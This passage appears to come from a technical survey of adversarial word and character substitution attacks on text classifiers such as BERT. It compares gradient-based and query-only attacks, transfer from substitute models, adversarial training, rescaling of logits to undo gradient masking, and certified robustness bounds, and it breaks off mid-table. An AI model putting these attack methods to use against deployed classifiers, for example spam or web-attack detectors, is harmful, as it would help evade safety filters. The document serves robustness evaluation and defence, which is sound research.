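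Greedy search, which tests word substitutions by querying the model, succeeded on 87.8% of SST-2 sentences against BERT and 91.1% against RoBERTa. HotFlip, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of substitutions, succeeded on 56.1% and 23.3%, respectively.

TextGrad needed more than access to gradients to beat the greedy search, as its results against BERT without restarts and random sampling show.

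| Attack | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 87.79 | 88.17 | 60.67 | 67.95 | 60.35 |
| TextGrad without restarts or sampling | 78.30 | 85.44 | 58.99 | 55.05 | 54.23 |
| TextGrad without restarts | 90.27 | 91.90 | 67.42 | 65.26 | 68.87 |
| Full TextGrad | 93.51 | 94.08 | 71.91 | 70.48 | 74.51 |

Without either technique, TextGrad did worse than the greedy search on all five datasets. With sampling alone, it did better on four, so its advantage seems to come mainly from sampling.

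The SST-2 budget test described earlier also covered HotFlip and the greedy search, and TextGrad had the highest success rate at every budget. The fourth column gives the highest rate among the five query-only attacks.

| Words the attack may change | HotFlip | Greedy search | Best query-only attack | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.26 | 18.04 | 20.11 | 31.56 |
| 10% | 27.48 | 49.23 | 53.60 | 56.78 |
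| 15% | 39.80 | 68.46 | 72.35 | 77.73 |
| 20% | 49.65 | 80.84 | 84.85 | 88.74 |
| 25% | 56.07 | 87.79 | 87.79 | 93.51 |
| 30% | 59.96 | 90.07 | 92.03 | 95.81 |

The lead from gradient access is largest at a 5% budget, which is surprising because gradients should matter least there. In a 20-word sentence, a 5% budget allows one change. With 50 candidates per word, there are only 1,000 possible edits, so a query-only attacker could try them all and find every one that flips the classifier's label. The greedy search misses some of these because it normally uses its one change on the word it ranked first.

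Part of the 5% lead may also come from TextGrad's limit on changed words, which holds only on average. TextGrad can therefore exceed the limit on some texts, and one extra word makes the most difference when the limit is a single word.

### Queries and gradient calls have different costs

Querying someone else's service may cost money, and the operator may limit the number of requests or notice hundreds of nearly identical messages. An attacker with gradient access runs the computation on their own hardware, where nobody else sees it. A gradient also provides more information than a query. For a 43-token news item, a score query to a four-topic classifier returns four numbers, while one backward pass through BERT returns 768 derivatives for each token, or about 33,000 in all.

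Those derivatives give an estimate of the effect of every possible swap at once. Testing 50 candidates at each of the 43 positions would take 2,150 queries, but each query would return the swap's true effect.

Counting only queries understates the computation that gradient attacks use. Hou and colleagues allowed the query-only attacks up to 2,000 queries per text. One TextGrad attempt takes 20 steps with 20 sampled versions each, which is 400 forward and 400 backward passes. A backward pass takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes, depending on whether the software also computes gradients for the parameters, which the attacker doesn't need. One attempt therefore uses about as much computation as 800 to 1,200 queries, and an attack that uses all ten restarts uses as much as 9,000 to 13,000.

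On difficult texts, TextGrad could use several times as much computation as its competitors, but raising their query cap would probably not have helped the greedy search much. For a 20-word sentence with a five-word budget, greedy search needs about 20 queries to rank the words and at most 250 to test replacements. The search then ends, because it never revisits an earlier choice. A query-only attack would need a different search method to use more queries.

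Type of access doesn't reliably predict run time on SST-2 either. TextFooler and BAE-R, which use only queries, took 1.0 and 1.2 seconds per text, while the gradient-based TextGrad took 3.7. But BBA, which also uses no gradients, took 9.4 seconds, probably spending much of that time choosing its next query.

### Using gradients from a different model

An attacker without the victim's parameters can still take gradients from a substitute. Guo and colleagues optimised GBDA's token probabilities on GPT-2, drew up to 1,000 texts from them, and submitted the texts to BERT one at a time until the label changed. This attack needs only BERT's labels, while the three query-only attacks they compared it with need its scores. The table gives success rates calculated from the paper's accuracy figures, with the average number of queries to BERT in brackets.

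| Attack on BERT | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA with BERT's gradients | 97.4 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| GBDA with GPT-2's gradients | 90.7 (107) | 97.3 (43) | 90.9 (116) |
| BERT-Attack | 88.9 (213) | 94.8 (273) | 87.7 (454) |
| TextFooler | 86.8 (357) | 93.2 (743) | 85.4 (1,134) |
| BAE | 86.3 (419) | 87.7 (434) | 74.2 (592) |

The transfer attack had a higher success rate than all three query-only attacks on these datasets and sent BERT fewer queries. Its query counts leave out the work on GPT-2, which the attacker does privately.

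On Yelp, the transfer attack beat the white-box version of GBDA. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because someone with BERT's parameters could have run the transfer attack too. The white-box version stopped after 100 draws per text, compared with 1,000 for the transfer attack. It also stayed closer to the original reviews, with an average similarity of 0.92 compared with the transfer attack's 0.83.

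The same GPT-2 probabilities also worked against fine-tuned versions of ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, with success rates of 82% to 94% on news items and reviews. Guo and colleagues suggest that GBDA captures failures common to many such models. They also found that the attack transferred better with a weaker similarity penalty, so part of its success on other models comes from larger changes to the text.

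When Hou and colleagues tested adversarial examples made for one model on another, success rates fell sharply. TextGrad's fell from 93–97% to 50–65%. BAE-R did slightly better than TextGrad in five of the six pairings of different models, although Hou and colleagues describe TextGrad as the best at transfer in nearly all cases. The extra misclassifications that TextGrad finds with gradients therefore seem largely specific to the model that supplied the gradients.

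### Why attacks transfer at all

Wang and colleagues' 2019 survey describes two explanations for adversarial examples that also help explain transfer. The first is that neural networks are close to linear in many places, so they make confident predictions even on text far from their training data. Networks of similar design will tend to share this weakness. The second is that networks learn "non-robust" features, patterns that predict the label in the training data but that a small edit can alter. Two models trained on the same data can learn the same patterns, as the SNLI models did when they came to associate "nobody" with contradiction.

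An attack on text can also appear to transfer because its edit changes the correct label, so every competent model should change its answer. The human tests fit this explanation. Readers usually gave TextFooler's texts their original label, and TextFooler had the lowest transfer rates in Hou and colleagues' comparison, at 21% to 38%. TextGrad and BAE-R had some of the highest rates, and annotators gave the opposite label to most of the sentences altered by these attacks.

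Adversarial examples also transfer much less well between models that have less in common. Wang and colleagues submitted examples from nine earlier papers to ParallelDots, a commercial sentiment service, which classified most of them correctly. One exception was the film review that Papernot and colleagues had altered to begin with "Excellent" instead of "I". These were single attempts with examples made for other models, so they are weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed by training a close substitute and trying repeatedly.

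### Comparisons from 2026

*WADBERT* tested a web-attack detector on two datasets, using one gradient-ranking attack and four query-only attacks. The gradient-ranking attack, A2T-MLM, takes its replacements from a masked language model and succeeded on 35.1% and 36.3% of requests. CLARE, the most successful query-only attack, succeeded on 24.5% and 31.3%, although it can also insert and merge words and changed far more of each request. The other three succeeded on 15.8% to 26.5%.

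A2T-MLM needed an average of 7 queries on one dataset and 57 on the other, while the query-only attacks needed 19 to 108 and 96 to 178, respectively. A2T-MLM should need fewer because one backward pass replaces the separate query per word that a deletion-based ranking requires. *WADBERT* warns against comparing these counts directly and notes that similarity scores don't guarantee that an altered request is still valid or still works as an attack. The attacks differ in the changes they make as well as in their access, so the gap in success rates can't be attributed to the gradient alone.

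*Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) cites a larger gap for Arabic from a 2023 study by Alshalan and Rekabdar. Gradient-based word substitutions reduced AraBERT's accuracy by 37%, and "edit-based" ones reduced it by 7%. For CaMeLBERT, the reductions were 36% and 10%. But the 2026 paper uses "edit-based" for attacks that ignore how much each word matters to the prediction. The comparison therefore shows the value of knowing which words matter, which an attacker could also learn by querying the model.

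The choice of permitted edits can matter more than whether the attacker has gradient access or only queries. In tests that used no gradients, Alajmi and colleagues inserted diacritics, the marks that indicate vowels in Arabic, and AraBERT's accuracy fell from 94% to 2%. The same kind of edit lowered the accuracy of another model, MARBERT, only from 99% to 94%. Diacritics can change the meaning of an Arabic word, so some of the flipped predictions may not be errors.

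Hummel and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to detect spam in text messages, and it classified 98.75% of 558 test messages correctly. They then applied a fixed series of changes to a few spam messages: look-alike characters ("netw0rk cust0mer"), extra spaces, and a friendly closing phrase. None of the messages they show went from spam to legitimate. After the characters changed, the classifier caught one it had originally missed.

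This test involved no search. A message with ten letters that have look-alikes can be written in $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways by swapping only those letters, and a fixed rule tries just one of them. Testing more messages would better estimate how often that one version works, but it would not show whether any of the other 1,023 does. Hummel and colleagues accept that their result doesn't establish broad robustness. The spam classifiers that Howe and colleagues attacked were about as accurate on unaltered emails, yet a gradient-guided search could flip about half of their predictions.

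## Attack success against defended models

A developer whose classifier is easy to fool can train it to resist attacks and then run the same attack again. If the success rate falls, the model may have fewer adversarial examples within the permitted edits, or it may have almost as many that the search no longer finds. Only the first change makes the model safer, and a tester can't tell which one happened from the success rate alone.

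### What HotFlip missed

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured the difference by permitting few enough edits to try every altered sentence. They attacked character-level networks trained on SST film-review sentences and allowed up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a character with one particular neighbour on the keyboard. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, so it has 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 altered versions. The most for any sentence was about 1.4 million.

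The table gives success rates calculated from their accuracy figures, in percent.

| Training | Clean accuracy | HotFlip success | Exhaustive search success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 54.3 | 87.1 |
| With random typos | 79.8 | 52.6 | 82.8 |
| With HotFlip's typos | 79.0 | 5.2 | 67.3 |

Training on HotFlip's examples reduced the true attack success rate by less than a quarter, although a test using only HotFlip would show a drop by a factor of ten. In one of the cases that HotFlip missed, a single typo, "sern" for "seen", changed the prediction from negative to positive.

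The gap between HotFlip and exhaustive search was much smaller when Huang and colleagues allowed up to three synonym replacements instead of typos. This gave at most 5,136 versions of a sentence, leaving fewer possible attacks for HotFlip to miss. Against the word-level model trained on HotFlip's examples, HotFlip succeeded on 9.6% of sentences and exhaustive search on 12.2%.

### Adversarial training with HotFlip

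Adversarial training tries to find parameters that keep the loss low even on the worst permitted version of each text:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)} \left[ \max_{x' \text{ permitted}} J(\theta, x', y) \right].$$

Solving the inner maximisation exactly would take an exhaustive search for every text at every training step. Developers approximate it with an attack, usually a fast and fairly weak one because it has to run so many times.

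*HotFlip* trained its character-level news classifier on adversarial examples. For each training text, the program flipped 20% of the characters, choosing all the flips from one backward pass. The test attack used the full beam search. Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained one model on examples from a query-only attack that tries random character changes, and another with noise added to the character embeddings.

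| Training | Clean error (%) | Attack success (%) | After-attack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27 | 98.16 | 1.7 |
| Query-only attack's examples | 8.60 | 95.63 | 4.0 |
| Noise on embeddings | 8.03 | 87.43 | 11.6 |
| HotFlip's examples | 7.65 | 69.32 | 28.3 |

Training on HotFlip's examples worked best and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered texts. The noise probably helped less because the points it produces mostly don't correspond to any real character, as with image-style attacks on embeddings.

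Even so, the defended model classified fewer than three in ten items correctly under attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the difference in strength between the two searches. The 69.32% attack success rate covers only character flips, because generating insertions and deletions was too slow for training. An attacker who could also insert and delete characters would do at least as well.

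### Adversarial training with TextGrad

Hou and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on adversarial examples that TextGrad generated from SST-2, with the attack shortened to 5 steps during training. Accuracy under attack rose from 6.04% to 50.58%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.14% to 80.40%. TextGrad's success rate fell from 93.5% to 37.1% ((80.40 − 50.58) / 80.40).

They also tested the model with three query-only attacks and compared it with a model trained on TextFooler's examples. The rates in the table are again calculated from their accuracies.

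| | Ordinary BERT | Trained on TextFooler | Trained on TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 93.1 | 88.2 | 80.4 |
| TextGrad success (%) | 93.5 | 81.8 | 37.1 |
| TextFooler success (%) | 82.8 | 43.6 | 57.8 |
| BERT-Attack success (%) | 86.4 | 76.4 | 65.6 |
| BAE-R success (%) | 86.6 | 77.5 | 48.8 |

Each defended model best resists the attack used in its training. Similarly, training Howe and colleagues' larger classifiers on adversarial suffixes gave them little protection against adversarial tokens at the start of a text.

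The 37.1% figure therefore overstates how well the defence works. A white-box attacker can also run BERT-Attack, which flips the model's prediction on 65.6% of the sentences it classified correctly and leaves the model's accuracy at 27.62% or lower. It is fairer to say that the defence reduced the highest known success rate from 93.5% to 65.6%.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy by 12.7 points, which means about 230 more errors on the 1,821 test sentences even without an attack. Some of that loss may come from bad training examples. When annotators read sentences that TextGrad had altered, they chose the original label less than half the time, but adversarial training teaches the model to keep that label, so the model is partly learning to label such sentences wrongly.

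Meng and colleagues gave up much less to make their model robust. They trained BERT on examples from their Geometry Attack, generating new ones for every batch, and tested it against the same attack as well as TextFooler, PWWS and BAE-R. All figures are percentages, with the value before adversarial training given first.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Geometry Attack success | Highest success of the four attacks |
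|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.2 → 94.4 | 86.2 → 20.7 | 87.6 → 26.1 |
| DBpedia | 99.2 → 99.0 | 79.6 → 13.9 | 79.6 → 17.7 |
| Yelp | 97.1 → 96.2 | 94.6 → 38.8 | 97.0 → 62.7 |
| IMDB | 92.3 → 92.0 | 98.7 → 51.4 | 99.2 → 79.1 |

The defence worked well against other attacks on the two topic datasets but poorly on the two sentiment datasets. PWWS flipped the predicted labels of 79.1% of the film reviews that the IMDB model had classified correctly. Film reviews are long, and their labels may depend on a few words of opinion, so an attacker has many more combinations to try than the training attack covered.

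Clean accuracy hardly changed on any dataset, which suggests that adversarial training need not cause a loss as large as the one on SST-2. The Geometry Attack filters its replacements using counter-fitted embeddings, which may have kept more of the training labels correct.

Meng and colleagues also examined how adversarial training changes the model's text vectors. For 1,000 AG News items, they measured the distance between the vector of the original text and that of an altered version that had fooled an ordinary BERT. The average distance was 2.4 in the ordinary model and 0.7 after adversarial training, while unrelated texts stayed about 4 apart. But the altered versions were made for the ordinary model, so the measurement doesn't show where the defended model would place examples made specifically for it.

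### A cheaper attack for training

Most adversarial training remains weak because the inner attack requires so much computation. Wang and colleagues designed their fast gradient projection method to reduce that computation. The method first lists each word's synonyms, defined as words within a distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted embeddings. It then scores every synonym with HotFlip's estimate for words, makes the highest-scoring replacement, runs the classifier again, and repeats until the label changes. Each replacement takes only one backward pass. An attack counts as a success only if it changes fewer than a quarter of the words.

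One attack took 29 seconds to attack 200 AG News items on an LSTM. The strongest attack in the comparison, a genetic algorithm called IGA, took 47,142 seconds, or about 13 hours. The faster attack was only slightly less effective, reducing the LSTM's accuracy from 90.5% to 31.0%, compared with 26.5% for IGA.

With an attack this fast, the program can generate new examples from the model's current parameters throughout training. The loss is

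$$\tilde{J} = \tfrac{1}{2} J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} J(\theta, x', y) + \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert F(x) - F(x') \rVert,$$

where $F$ gives the model's logits and $x'$ is the altered text. The last term, called logit pairing, penalises the model for giving the two versions different scores.

On AG News, a convolutional network trained this way classified 178 of 200 sampled items correctly before any attack and 176 after each of five attacks. Each attack's success rate was therefore 1.1%, with a Wilson interval from about 0.3% to 4%. IGA's success rate against the same network with ordinary training was 65.7%. On Yahoo! Answers, a harder dataset with ten topics, the highest success rate was 95.1% with ordinary training and 13.2% with this training.

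Logit pairing accounts for much of the AG News result. With standard adversarial training alone, IGA's success rate was 16.2%. Adding TRADES, another method from image research, removed nearly all the benefit, and IGA succeeded on 67.6% of items. TRADES worked better for Hou and colleagues, lowering TextGrad's success rate against their BERT from 37.1% to 31.4%. The two experiments differ in model, dataset and attack, so it's unclear which difference matters.

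All five attacks choose their edits using the classifier's scores or gradients, so a defence that made those scores less informative would lower the success rate even if the classifier were no more robust. Exhaustive search on a few short texts would help to rule out this explanation for the rate near 1%.

### Masked gradients

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily an illusory defence can arise. Extreme confidence alone made text classifiers look up to three times as robust, although it removed no adversarial examples.

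Take a classifier that gives a positive review logits of 20 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". The softmax probability of "positive" is

$$p = \frac{e^{20}}{e^{20} + e^{0}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20}} \approx 0.999999998.$$

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the "positive" logit is $-(1 - p)$, or about −0.000000002. The gradients that reach the word embeddings shrink by the same factor, so they are almost zero, which is an example of gradient masking.

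Query-only attacks have the same problem. If replacing one word cuts the "positive" logit from 20 to 18, the attack is closer to changing the label, but the probability only falls from 0.999999998 to 0.99999998. Both round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the replacement appears to have no effect.

The attacker can undo this by dividing all the logits by a constant $T$, called the temperature. With $T = 10$, the logits become 2 and 0, and the probability of "positive" is 88.1%. The replacement now lowers it to 85.8%, a drop that any search would detect. The derivative with respect to the original logit becomes $-(1 - p)/T$, or −0.012, nearly six million times as large as before. Dividing every logit by the same positive number can't change which is largest, so the rescaled copy gives every text the same label as the original, and any altered text that fools the copy also fools the original.

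The attacker chooses the temperature $T$ at which the model's probabilities best fit the labels on a set of texts. This requires the logits, which an attacker with white-box access always has.

### Rates before and after rescaling

Raina and colleagues studied the effect on BERT, RoBERTa and a later relative, DeBERTa, using Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews), AG News and a set of tweets labelled with six emotions. The table shows the success rates of TextFooler and the character-level DeepWordBug against DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, calculated from the reported accuracies.

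| Model | TextFooler, before (%) | TextFooler, after (%) | DeepWordBug, before (%) | DeepWordBug, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.0 | 80.0 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| Ordinary, with logits scaled up | 38.9 | 80.0 | 26.3 | 75.7 |
| DDi adversarial training | 35.7 | 79.1 | 24.1 | 74.0 |
| PGD adversarial training, normalised gradients | 34.5 | 80.0 | 24.3 | 70.9 |
| ASCC adversarial training, normalised gradients | 38.1 | 82.8 | 23.2 | 69.5 |

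Multiplying an ordinary model's logits by a large number doesn't change its predictions, so it has exactly the same adversarial examples as before. But this change halved TextFooler's success rate in one test, and on AG News it cut the rate from 66% to under 10%.

In the last three models, the overconfidence was an accident, so a developer could easily have published the low success rates in good faith. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step in DDi, a form of adversarial training from image research, that rescales every parameter update to a fixed length. Adding this step to ordinary training raised the model's average confidence from 97.1% to 99.96%, and adding it to PGD and ASCC, two other forms of adversarial training, had the same effect. Without the step, rescaling the logits barely changed the success rates against models trained with PGD or ASCC.

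The attacks in these tests rank words by how much the scores change and don't compute gradients, so the evidence for true gradients comes from the mathematics above. Raina and colleagues showed that the ranking breaks down by comparing TextFooler's ranking of the words in each review for the ordinary model and the overconfident copy. The average rank correlation was only 0.29. With two classes and exact arithmetic, the two rankings should be nearly identical, so rounding probably causes much of the disorder.

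Transferring adversarial examples from another model is a less reliable check. Examples that DeepWordBug made for the ordinary model fooled the DDi model on 44.8% of reviews, compared with 24.1% when attacking the DDi model directly and 74.0% after rescaling.

Extreme underconfidence in a model also hinders attacks, and fitting the temperature to labelled texts did not remove this obstacle. Raina and colleagues had to search for the temperature at which an attack did the most damage. They recommend that every robustness test include some form of rescaling.

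High-temperature training was also tested as a defence, with the temperature set to 200 during training and back to 1 afterwards. This training pushes the logits of different classes further apart, so an edit has to move them further to change the label. The defence still gave modest gains after rescaling. TextFooler's success rate was 69.4%, compared with 78.8% for the same training at normal temperature, and DeepWordBug's was 59.8%, compared with 76.2%.

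### When only one attack fails

A margin loss avoids softmax saturation because it works on the logits directly. If the "positive" logit is 20 and the "negative" one is 0, the loss is 20, and its slope with respect to the "positive" logit is 1 at any level of confidence. GBDA and TextGrad both use a margin loss, but one defence stopped GBDA almost completely and had hardly any effect on TextGrad.

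Hou and colleagues attacked a BERT model on SST-2 that was defended with ASCC, which trains a model to resist shifts in its embeddings. ASCC restricts each shifted embedding to a weighted average of the embeddings of a word's synonyms, so the shifts stay close to real substitutions.

| Attack | Uses | Ordinary BERT | BERT with ASCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | Gradients | 85.70 | 27.71 |
| HotFlip | Gradients | 56.07 | 61.55 |
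| TextFooler | Queries | 82.84 | 83.46 |
| BBA | Queries | 85.96 | 91.69 |
| TextGrad | Gradients | 93.51 | 92.00 |

ASCC prevents about two-thirds of GBDA's successful attacks, but the other four attacks in the table succeed about as often as they do without it, or slightly more often. Testing with GBDA alone would therefore overstate ASCC's protection. BBA, which only queries the model, was enough to expose the weakness, succeeding on more than nine in ten sentences.

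Hou and colleagues don't explain GBDA's failure. It may fail because it computes its gradients on blends of token embeddings, and ASCC trains the model to classify blends of synonyms correctly. TextGrad computes its gradients on real sentences, so it wouldn't have this problem. This would fit the results on RTE, where GBDA succeeded on 34.7% of texts against ASCC and TextGrad on 67.5%, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

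The other five defences in the comparison didn't do much better on SST-2. Two added attacked texts to the training data, and three perturbed the embeddings during training. TextGrad's success rate was at least 89% against each, compared with 93.5% against ordinary BERT.

On RTE, TextGrad succeeded more often against four of the six defended models (78% to 87%) than against the undefended one (72%). The RTE sample is small, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the results give no sign that those four defences helped. None of the six defended models had trained on TextGrad's examples, and a defence tested only on familiar attacks may fail in the same way.

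### Certified bounds

Running more attacks can raise the known success rate but cannot lower it. To show that no attack will succeed on a text, a tester needs a certificate, a proof that every permitted edit leaves the prediction correct.

Interval bound propagation can prove that no permitted word substitution will change a classifier's prediction, without trying the substitutions one by one. For each word, it finds the lowest and highest value in each embedding dimension across all permitted substitutes. It then uses these ranges to calculate lower and upper bounds on each layer's outputs, ending with the logits. If the correct class's logit stays above the others in the worst case, the text is certified.

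Suppose a two-word text gets the score $2z_1 - z_2$, and a positive score means the correct label. If substitutions can move $z_1$ between 0.4 and 1.0, and $z_2$ between −0.2 and 0.3, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. This score is positive, so no combination of substitutions can change the label. The calculation takes about as long with a million combinations as with ten.

The bounds can be much too pessimistic because the method does not track how values depend on each other. If two units in a layer both output the same number $z$ between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, so a text the method cannot certify may still be safe.

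Developers can reduce the pessimism by adding the worst-case loss to the training objective. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues did this for IMDB classifiers in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019). They let an attacker replace each word in a review with one of up to eight similar words, which gave the median review about $10^{31}$ versions. A convolutional network trained this way provably kept the right label on 74.2% of reviews. Its clean accuracy was 81%, compared with 89% after ordinary training.

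Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while running a genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

Huang and colleagues applied the same method to typos. After they trained the SST character-level model for certification, exhaustive search succeeded on only 1.5% of the sentences the model had classified correctly, compared with 67.3% after training on HotFlip's examples. Clean accuracy fell from 79.8% to 74.2%.

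A simpler way to guarantee robustness would be to give all similar words the same embedding. Jia and colleagues found that chains of similar words would then merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into one group. That group included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so a sentiment classifier could not distinguish between them.

### Limits on depth, and randomised smoothing

Both of these 2019 experiments used small networks, and Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to get looser as networks got deeper. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds for BERT were too loose to use. Training for certification can also reduce the clean accuracy of recurrent networks, which fell from 75.1% to 51.2% when Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM this way on Yahoo! Answers.

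Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the model as a closed box. The system makes many random versions of a text, for example by replacing words with random synonyms, classifies each one, and returns the most common label. An attacker who changes a few words changes only some of these versions. Suppose 90% of the versions of a review are labelled "positive", and the permitted edits can alter at most 30% of the versions. At least 60% will still be labelled "positive", so the system will return the same label.

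*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes a certificate that works with any model structure, so it covers models that read pieces of words. However, a smoothing certificate applies to the majority vote, not the underlying classifier. The system estimates the vote from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty, and each prediction takes many runs of the model.

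Random replacements can also reduce accuracy. The 2022 paper on causal intervention reports that one smoothing method, SAFER, gained some robustness only when its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%, because it allowed many unrelated words as replacements. The paper's own method, CISS, smooths the model's internal representation of the text instead. It certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews, about seven points more than the next-best method on each dataset.

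### Bracketing the worst case

An attack and a certificate limit the true worst-case success rate from opposite sides. Every text that an attack flips is certainly vulnerable, and every certified text is certainly safe. The rest are undecided. If $A$ is the clean accuracy, $B$ the accuracy after the attack and $C$ the certified accuracy, all on the same texts, then

$$\frac{A - B}{A} \;\leq\; \text{worst-case ASR} \;\leq\; \frac{A - C}{A}.$$

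Suppose a model classifies 80% of texts correctly before an attack and 70% after it, and is certified to stay correct on 60%. The worst-case success rate is at least (80 − 70) / 80, or 12.5%, and at most (80 − 60) / 80, or 25%. A stronger attack could raise the lower bound, and a tighter proof could reduce the upper bound.

Jia and colleagues give both accuracies for three versions of their IMDB convolutional network.

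| Training | Accuracy after genetic attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With random substitutions | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| For certification | 75.0 | 74.2 |

For the network trained for certification, the attack result and the certified bound put the worst-case success rate between about 7.4% and 8.4%, so a better attack could raise it by only about one percentage point. The network trained on random substitutions also looks more robust than the ordinary one, but its true worst-case accuracy could be from 0.3% to 35.2%. The attack may have missed many adversarial examples, or the bounds may be very loose for a network that wasn't trained to tighten them.

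An attack and a certificate give upper and lower bounds on the same robust accuracy only if they allow exactly the same edits. A certificate for synonym substitutions doesn't cover misspellings or added suffixes, which an attacker can also use.

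## Comparing attack success rates between studies

Two attack success rates are comparable only if both attacks ran under the same conditions, and conditions often differ between papers. Guo and colleagues report that GBDA cut BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 2.5%, a success rate of 97.4%. When Hou and colleagues ran GBDA on the same dataset and the same type of model, it succeeded on 70.3% of items. The gap is almost the same for TextFooler, although it uses no gradients. Guo and colleagues report a success rate of 86.8% for it, and Hou and colleagues report 59.4%.

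### The same attacks in three papers

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports a third figure for TextFooler, which succeeded on 79.6% of AG News items against an undefended BERT. The paper introduced a benchmark for defences because earlier papers differed in how they generated synonyms, how many queries they allowed and how many words an attack could change.

| | Guo and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
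|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA success (%) | 97.4 | 70.3 | – |
| BERT-Attack success (%) | 88.9 | 62.4 | 71.0 |
| TextFooler success (%) | 86.8 | 59.4 | 79.6 |
| Victim model | BERT from the TextAttack library | BERT they fine-tuned for five epochs | BERT with 94.5% clean accuracy |
| Word limit for BERT-Attack and TextFooler | None stated | 25% | 30% |
| Query limit for BERT-Attack and TextFooler | None stated | 2,000 | 50 times the number of words |
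| GBDA's similarity weight | Tuned between 20 and 200 | 200 | – |

Sampling error can't explain gaps of 27 points. Even if Hou and colleagues had attacked only 100 items, the margin of error on their GBDA figure would be about ±9 points.

The most likely cause of the difference in GBDA's results is the weight on its similarity penalty. Guo and colleagues tuned the weight on held-out data but don't report the value they chose for AG News. Hou and colleagues used 200, the top of the range Guo and colleagues tuned over. When Guo and colleagues tested weights of 10, 20 and 50, the attack needed more queries at higher weights to lower the classifier's accuracy to the same level. This supports the explanation, but the test covered only transfer attacks, and its weights were all well below 200.

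On MNLI, the only other dataset in both papers, Hou and colleagues used a weight of 50, and GBDA succeeded on 93.4% of examples. The GBDA paper has two results for the matching test set, which work out to 88% and 92%. Hou and colleagues' set-up therefore doesn't weaken GBDA on every dataset, and the large gap appears where they used the highest weight. The victim models also differ, so this is not a controlled test.

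Liu and colleagues ran GBDA on AG News and reported a 96.3% success rate. The clean accuracy was 95.1%, the same as in the original run, so they probably attacked the same checkpoint (saved set of parameters). Their result suggests that the high success rate is reproducible, but it doesn't show which setting produces it.

TextFooler has no similarity weight, so its gap needs another explanation. The word limit can matter. When Hou and colleagues raised it from 5% to 30% on SST-2, TextFooler's success rate rose from 14.6% to 86.7%. But most of that rise came early, and the last step, from 25% to 30%, added only 3.8 points. Their AG News test and Li and colleagues' test differ by that same step, which is about 11 words against 13 in an average item. That seems too small to explain a 20-point difference. Having no limit at all could explain more of the gap with the GBDA paper.

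The query limits probably matter little. TextFooler averaged 317 queries in the benchmark and 357 in the GBDA paper, far below either cap.

The remaining difference is the victim models. Their effect can't be worked out from these papers, because none of them ran TextFooler under identical rules on all three BERTs. Hou and colleagues' results for other architectures give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. On AG News, TextFooler's success rate was between 59% and 64% against BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. On SST-2, it was 83% against BERT and about 70% against the other two.

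It is unclear which BERT model TextFooler's 86.8% success rate was measured on. Guo and colleagues write that they ran the competing attacks on TextAttack's BERT, which has a clean accuracy of 95.1%. Their results table shows BERT-Attack reducing accuracy from 95.1% to 10.6%, but their review of earlier attacks gives the drop as 94.2% to 10.6%. The BERT that Jin and colleagues attacked had a clean accuracy of 94.2%, so some of the figures for competing attacks may come from a different model. Starting from 94.2% would lower TextFooler's rate only to 86.6%, but GBDA and TextFooler would then have attacked different models.

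Rankings also differ between papers. BERT-Attack is two or three points ahead of TextFooler in two papers and almost nine points behind in the benchmark. GBDA's lead over BERT-Attack is more stable, at 8.5 points in the GBDA paper and 7.9 in the TextGrad paper. Taking GBDA's 97.4% from one paper and BERT-Attack's 71.0% from another would instead give a lead of 26 points. Leads measured within a single paper can also vary from one paper to the next. GBDA is 11 points ahead of BAE in the GBDA paper, but only two ahead of the variant BAE-R in Hou and colleagues' test.

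### Separating the search from the rules

A comparison within one paper can also mislead if each attack keeps its own rules. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than the GeneticAttack paper had reported for its method. However, TextFooler accepted replacement words with a cosine similarity to the original as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack required 0.75, so the higher rate doesn't establish that TextFooler had the better search.

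Morris and colleagues separated the two explanations by testing both searches under the same rules, against BERT on 1,000 MR reviews. TextFooler's greedy search never revisits an earlier choice. The genetic search keeps a population of altered texts, combines parts of the more successful ones and changes random words in the results.

| Rules | Greedy success (%) | Genetic success (%) | Greedy queries | Genetic queries |
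|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original rules | 91.1 | 95.0 | 77 | 3,226 |
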